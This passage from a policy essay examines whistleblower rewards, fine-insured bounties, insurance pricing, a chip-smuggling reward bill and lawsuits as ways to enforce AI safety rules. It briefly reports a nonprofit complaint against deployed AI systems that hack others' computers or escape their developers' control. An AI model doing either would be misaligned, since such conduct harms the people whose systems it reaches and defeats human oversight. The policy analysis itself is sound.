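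Rewards may also produce better evidence, because a whistleblower whose payment depends on a proven case has a reason to bring documents instead of suspicions. Luskin reports that whistleblowers' tips accounted for around 70 percent of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. That figure doesn't show how many of them would have come forward without a reward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales's comparison of health care with other industries is better evidence that money motivates whistleblowers.

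Rewards also give insiders a reason to delay reporting. Each violation of SB 53 carries its own fine, so an employee who knows of one unreported incident could wait for four more and raise the largest possible reward from $300,000 to $1.5 million. The SEC discourages this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay. Competition also helps, because a colleague might report first. An AI reward program could pay one fixed award for the first confirmed report of a problem, however many violations follow, so that waiting would only increase the risk of earning nothing.

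Companies worry that employees will go straight to the government and leave a dangerous model running in the meantime. The SEC sensibly addresses this by letting employees who report internally first keep that earlier date if they go to the agency within 120 days, so they don't lose their place in line. Brook Jackson told her supervisors repeatedly before she went to a regulator, even though she could have earned a share of any recovery. For AI, the period should be much shorter, because an agent can do a great deal of harm in four months.

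Leaks are the most serious danger. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a law protecting every disclosure could help criminals or foreign governments copy a dangerous ability, and could let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring their staff. Paying rewards only to people who report in confidence to a designated office could reduce this danger. The law could still protect people who speak publicly when every other channel has failed, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, without paying them.

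Trade secret law already allows confidential reports to the government, but only about suspected violations of law. An insider who describes a lawful but dangerous model could be sued for revealing secrets. Any reward program would have to protect those reports too. It would also have to cancel contracts that make workers give up their right to whistleblower awards. In a 2024 letter to the SEC, whistleblowers said OpenAI's agreements did this. OpenAI says it has since corrected them.

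A government that pays for warnings also needs people who can understand them and officials with the power to act. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to force a company to change its behavior. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, needed five days to confirm the weakness that OpenAI had described, even though OpenAI had offered supporting evidence. An anonymous employee's warning about an unreleased model would be much harder to check, because the company would still hold the model and the records of what the model did.

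## Rewards for outsiders who report illegal AI work and misuse

An outsider who hopes for a share of a fine must prove an offense, although employees may have good reason to report a dangerous model that breaks no law. The economist Robin Hanson proposes paying outsiders to prove nearly every kind of crime. He described the plan in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and later named it the fine-insured bounty.

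### How a fine-insured bounty works

The law sets a fine and a bounty for each offense. Anyone may investigate at their own expense, and they collect the bounty if they convince a court that someone is guilty. The offender owes the fine, and an insurer pays it if the offender can't, so everyone must carry insurance for at least a few million dollars. Going without insurance might be the only offense that still needs an official punishment other than a fine.

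Suppose the fine and the bounty for dumping chemicals in a river are both $100,000. A hunter films a truck emptying drums into the water, traces the owner and spends $20,000 proving the case. The owner's insurer pays the $100,000, and the hunter makes $80,000. The insurer then imposes the punishment the owner agreed to when he bought the policy. Hanson would let these policies include prison or exile.

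The insurer loses money whenever a hunter wins, so it has reason to keep its clients out of trouble. It can charge risky people more and offer discounts to those who accept limits on what they do. Overcoming Bias' *Who Vouches For You?* mentions curfews, ankle bracelets and letting the insurer read a client's email.

In Overcoming Bias' *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson sets fines by the same formula as Landes and Posner, harm divided by the chance of detection, and adds enforcement costs. In Overcoming Bias' *Expand Bounty Hunting*, he partly answers their warning about too many hunters. The bounty would start low and rise with time, so easy cases would earn small bounties. Only one firm at a time could prosecute, normally the first whose odds of winning in a betting market pass a set level. That would prevent duplicate prosecutions, but firms might still duplicate the search for evidence.

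### A bounty on AI research

Andrew Quinn applied the idea to AI, partly in jest. In his example, Arkansas fines anyone $1,000 for trying to advance AI and gives the money to whoever turned them in.

Colleagues would be the most useful bounty hunters. In an illegal laboratory with 30 staff, one person could report the other 29 and collect $29,000. If each of the 30 has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one will is 79 percent. An illegal project would have to stay very small to avoid being reported, and few people can advance AI alone.

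Under Quinn's plan, people could sell even a suspicion to insurers, who could use it to adjust their prices. Someone who kept buying the processors used to train AI might pay a higher premium, as a driver who runs red lights does.

The advocacy site Extinction Bounties also promotes paying bounties to outsiders who report illegal AI work. Its *Compare and Contrast* argues that bounties have an advantage over ordinary liability insurance because hunters can act before a disaster, but a public inspector could also enforce the same safety rule in advance.

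### What the insurance would cost

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a person breaks Quinn's ban in a given year, and that hunters catch everyone who does. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is

0.01 × $1,000 = $10 a year

A $1,000 fine would not deter a company that expects to earn billions, so the fine has to reflect the possible harm. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States roughly $16 trillion, according to an estimate cited by Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Suppose an illegal training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that large, so its expected harm is $16 billion. If hunters catch half of these runs, the fine should be $32 billion, ignoring enforcement costs. A developer with a 1 percent chance of starting such a run has a 0.5 percent chance of owing the fine, and its premium is

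0.005 × $32 billion = $160 million a year

That is also 1 percent of the $16 billion harm. The detection rate doesn't affect the premium, because halving the chance of being caught doubles the fine. In principle, the developer pays for exactly the risk it imposes on others, and a leading AI company could afford the premium.

The insurer is the weak point. With ten such clients it would collect $1.6 billion a year, so paying out $32 billion for one conviction would use up 20 years of premiums. It would have to hold that much from the start in case the conviction came in the first year. The September 11 attacks caused losses of about the same size, $32.5 billion, and Trout recalls that insurers then quickly cut their terrorism coverage or left the market. Insurers already balk at covering the multibillion-dollar lawsuits that OpenAI and Anthropic face.

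Clients could also be fined at the same time. If a court ruled that a common training method was illegal, all ten clients might owe $32 billion at once. An insurer uses the premiums of clients who have a good year to pay for those who have a bad one, which is impossible if they all have a bad year together.

The government could cap the fine at an amount insurers can pay, but the fine would then deter much less. With a $1 billion cap and a 50 percent detection rate, the expected fine is $500 million, about 3 percent of the expected harm. For the largest risks, the government would still need to use closure or prison, and to pay the hunter from public money.

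### When insurers make their clients safer

Insurance can make people more careless because the insurer pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter this by making clients pay part of each loss, pricing each client separately, monitoring behavior and refusing to cover clients who are too risky. Whether insurance makes clients more or less careful overall depends on which effect is larger, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025).

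Trout concludes that insurers help most when clients take too little care on their own. Some companies could never pay for the damage they might do, and many underestimate rare disasters. He thinks AI developers have both problems, and that competition for customers makes both worse.

Nuclear power is his most encouraging precedent. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report had estimated one every 20,000 years. Cybersecurity is less encouraging. After some attacks, insurers supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

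Insurers would be even more tempted to hide evidence under a fine-insured bounty, since they pay only if a hunter can prove the offense. A short story in Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* is meant to show how well insurers would police their clients, but it also illustrates this temptation, apparently by accident. An underwriter has bought documents showing that a farming company's site is dangerously built. He uses them to justify charging a job applicant a quarter of her salary, but he doesn't tell the authorities. When the company fails, his firm is rumored to have sold the documents to the company's founder at a large profit. A law would have to require insurers to hand over such evidence.

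Trout's own proposal is narrower than Hanson's. He would require a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a nonprofit insurer that they own together, and bar them from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it did not fund his research. His evidence also comes mostly from accidents, and insurers can normally refuse to pay when a client has been reckless. Hanson's insurers would have to pay even for deliberate crimes.

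### False charges, hush money and monitoring

A bounty hunter might plant evidence. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* replies that hunters earn nothing without a conviction, but London's thief-takers were paid on the same terms and hired false witnesses to get convictions. Hanson's better answer is that an insurer facing a large fine will pay for a good defense. Joshua Kidden, the porter hanged in 1754, had nobody with a financial stake in his acquittal. But Hanson also suggests that courts might do without juries and accept weaker proof. That would be a mistake for AI offenses, because much of the evidence would be computer files that a skilled hunter could fake.

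A hunter might also take money to keep quiet, as the English informers did. In an example from Extinction Bounties, a laboratory facing a $50 million fine offers a hunter $15 million, which is more than the $10 million bounty. Raising the bounty to $50 million would prevent this, but offenders could then recover their fines by reporting themselves. Extinction Bounties concedes under *What About Turning Yourself In?* that self-reporting can make sense, though only once. With a $40 million bounty, self-reporting would cost an offender $10 million, but a bribe of between $40 million and $50 million would still benefit both the laboratory and the hunter.

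No bounty prevents both tricks completely, but hush money is less of a problem in a large laboratory. Paying 30 employees $15 million each would cost $450 million, nine times the fine.

The monitoring is harder to defend. As careful clients accept it in return for lower premiums, those who refuse start to look guilty and pay more. Extinction Bounties counts this as a benefit. It would benefit insurers, but someone who is legally required to buy insurance and can't afford it without sharing her email has not really chosen to share it. Hunters would want private evidence too, and Hanson admits he is not sure how to handle their access to it.

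The cost of insurance could stop lawful research as well. Suppose an academic never breaks the law but has a 0.1 percent chance each year of being wrongly convicted. If the fine is $50 million, her fair premium is $50,000 a year. Safety researchers would probably pay more than most, because they sometimes train models to misbehave to study them, which could look like an offense.

How well bounties work depends heavily on how the law defines the offense. A ban on "trying to advance AI" could cover designing a faster chip or publishing a mathematical proof. A ban on unlicensed training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would be much clearer, and a data center's records could prove a violation. Developers could stop just below the threshold, so legislators would have to keep changing it, but that is still better than asking bounty hunters to decide what counts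 as progress.

No government appears to have adopted a fine-insured bounty for AI. A reward for reporting something that is already clearly illegal would be a more sensible first step.

### A reward for reporting smuggled chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, but it often learns about violations late. According to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a processor's circuits, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. An independent firm, TechInsights, discovered this by taking a Huawei chip apart.

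The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward people who report such violations. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the fine the government collects. Other terms deal with familiar problems:

- Foreigners may claim rewards, and anyone may report anonymously, though the department can ask for a name before it pays.
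- The department has 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if it is, to open an investigation.
- A person must swear to the information under penalty of perjury to receive an award.
- The department may ban people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible.
- Employers may not retaliate, and a fired whistleblower can win back the job and double the lost pay.

The Senate passed the bill without opposition on May 20, 2026, and sent it to the House, which has apparently not voted on it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a similar bill 43 to 1 in April, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), but the reward bill does not seem to be one of them. It will lapse in January 2027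 unless the House passes it first.

BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction, so a $100 million shipment could lead to a $200 million fine and a reward of $20 million to $60 million. But many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. If the government could collect only $2 million from one of them, the reward would be $200,000 to $600,000. The bill therefore gives people much more reason to report big companies with assets in the United States than to report small resellers. An earlier version covered only penalties above $1 million, but the Senate sensibly dropped that minimum.

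Outsiders could qualify for a reward, because the bill accepts information from a person's own analysis as well as inside knowledge. Someone who buys a suspicious chip and takes it apart might earn one, but a firm like TechInsights could not, because only individuals can claim. A person who warns the company first might get nothing if the company then tells the government, because the government would already have the information from another source. According to Lawfare, this is how TechInsights' finding reached the government: it told TSMC, which reported the violation. The House could fix this by copying the SEC's rule, which counts a tip from the date the whistleblower told the company if they go to the SEC within 120 days.

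IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, considers staged violations highly unlikely because the reward comes out of the offender's penalty. Someone who smuggled chips in order to report himself would lose at least 70 percent of the fine, but this reasoning doesn't cover a bounty hunter who talks somebody else into smuggling. The bill bars most rewards for evidence that a person obtained by committing a crime, though IAPS itself thinks the exceptions may be too broad. The False Claims Act lets a court cut the share of a relator who planned the fraud, and the chips bill should include the same rule.

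IAPS also worries that BIS would have a reason to seek bigger fines than a case deserves, because after paying awards it could spend the rest of the reward fund on general enforcement. IAPS would limit the fund to awards and the cost of running the program. The sums may be modest anyway. The median annual total of penalties since 2011 is $29 million, so even if every penalty in a median year had come from a tip, the rewards would have been between $2.9 million and $8.7 million.

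### Paying for reports of misuse

No AI company or government appears to pay outsiders specifically for identifying people who misuse AI, so there is no direct evidence of how well such rewards would work. AI companies pay bounties for finding flaws and jailbreaks. A person who reports a fraudster or a terrorist may earn a reward under existing laws, whether or not the offender used AI.

An outsider usually sees only the result of misuse, such as a fake video, a fraudulent email or an advertisement for a hacking tool. The AI company has the account details and the conversation. The outsider may not know which company's model was involved, or whether the offender ran a free model on their own computer, in which case no company has any records.

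Most accusations could easily be false. Suppose a hunter uses software to search 100,000 dating profiles for scammers who rely on chatbots, and 100 of the profiles belong to such scammers. The software catches 99 percent of the scammers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It produces 99 correct reports and 999 false ones, so about 9 percent of the reports would be confirmed. To check the reports, an AI company would have to look for the private conversations of about ten innocent people for every scammer it found. If the hunter didn't know which model the scammers used, several companies would have to run the same search.

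Misuse is also very cheap to stage. A hunter could open a $20 account under a false name, have the chatbot write some scam letters, report the account and collect $500. IAPS's reply about smuggling would not help here, because the company would pay the reward and the "offender" would lose only an account he no longer needed. A hunter could also persuade a teenager in an online forum to do something illegal and then report him.

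A company that wanted to try such a bounty should therefore pay for reports on sellers of criminal AI tools, who have to advertise, rather than for each account it closes. A hunter could supply the advertisement, the payment details and proof that strangers had bought the tool before the hunter got involved. The company could then try to match the tool to the accounts behind it without searching through ordinary users' conversations. It should pay only when it confirms the match, and leave the rest to the police.

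### Lawsuits without a bounty

Some private groups sue AI companies with no prospect of a reward. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

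The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Their complaint names five practices that they consider unlawful, as listed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
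- deploying advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs first have to show that they lost money or property because of these practices. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, which had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Time and money spent on the lawsuit itself don't count.

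The plaintiffs must then show that the practices are unlawful or unfair. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the whole community. The hacking claim looks strongest, because breaking into computers is already illegal and the plaintiffs can cite recent incidents. It is much harder to argue that existing law forbids developing a more intelligent model. A judge who agreed with the plaintiffs only about hacking could order something much narrower than a freeze, such as a ban on testing agents with live internet access.

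If the nonprofits win, they can get a court order and may be able to recover their lawyers' fees, but the Unfair Competition Law doesn't give private plaintiffs damages or a share of any penalty. Only public prosecutors can seek civil penalties under the law.

| | Chips bill | Qui tam suit | Nonprofits' suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed | The public | The government | The plaintiffs, who must prove a loss |
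| Who controls the case | The government | The relator, unless the government takes over | The plaintiffs |
| Can the government drop it? | Yes | Yes, with a judge's approval | No |
| What the private person can win | 10 to 30 percent of the collected fine | Usually 15 to 30 percent of the recovery | A court order, and perhaps legal fees |

The nonprofits have an advantage because the government can't drop their case. Brook Jackson lost her suit over Pfizer's vaccine trial after the government asked a court to end it, and the federal government also wants rapid AI development. But nonprofits can bring only as many cases as their donors will pay for. Their complaint also relies heavily on known incidents and company leaders' public statements. A lawsuit like this can try to stop a known danger and may force companies to hand over documents, but it gives nobody a financial reason to find hidden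 dangers.

As of November 13, no court had ruled on the suit. State governments are asking for similar orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though Florida's request may not have been the reason. Eight more states sued in October, seeking financial penalties and limits on models that improve themselves.

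Private suits can also work against safety efforts. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate case that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. Companies that coordinate a pause for safety may therefore have to defend it in court.
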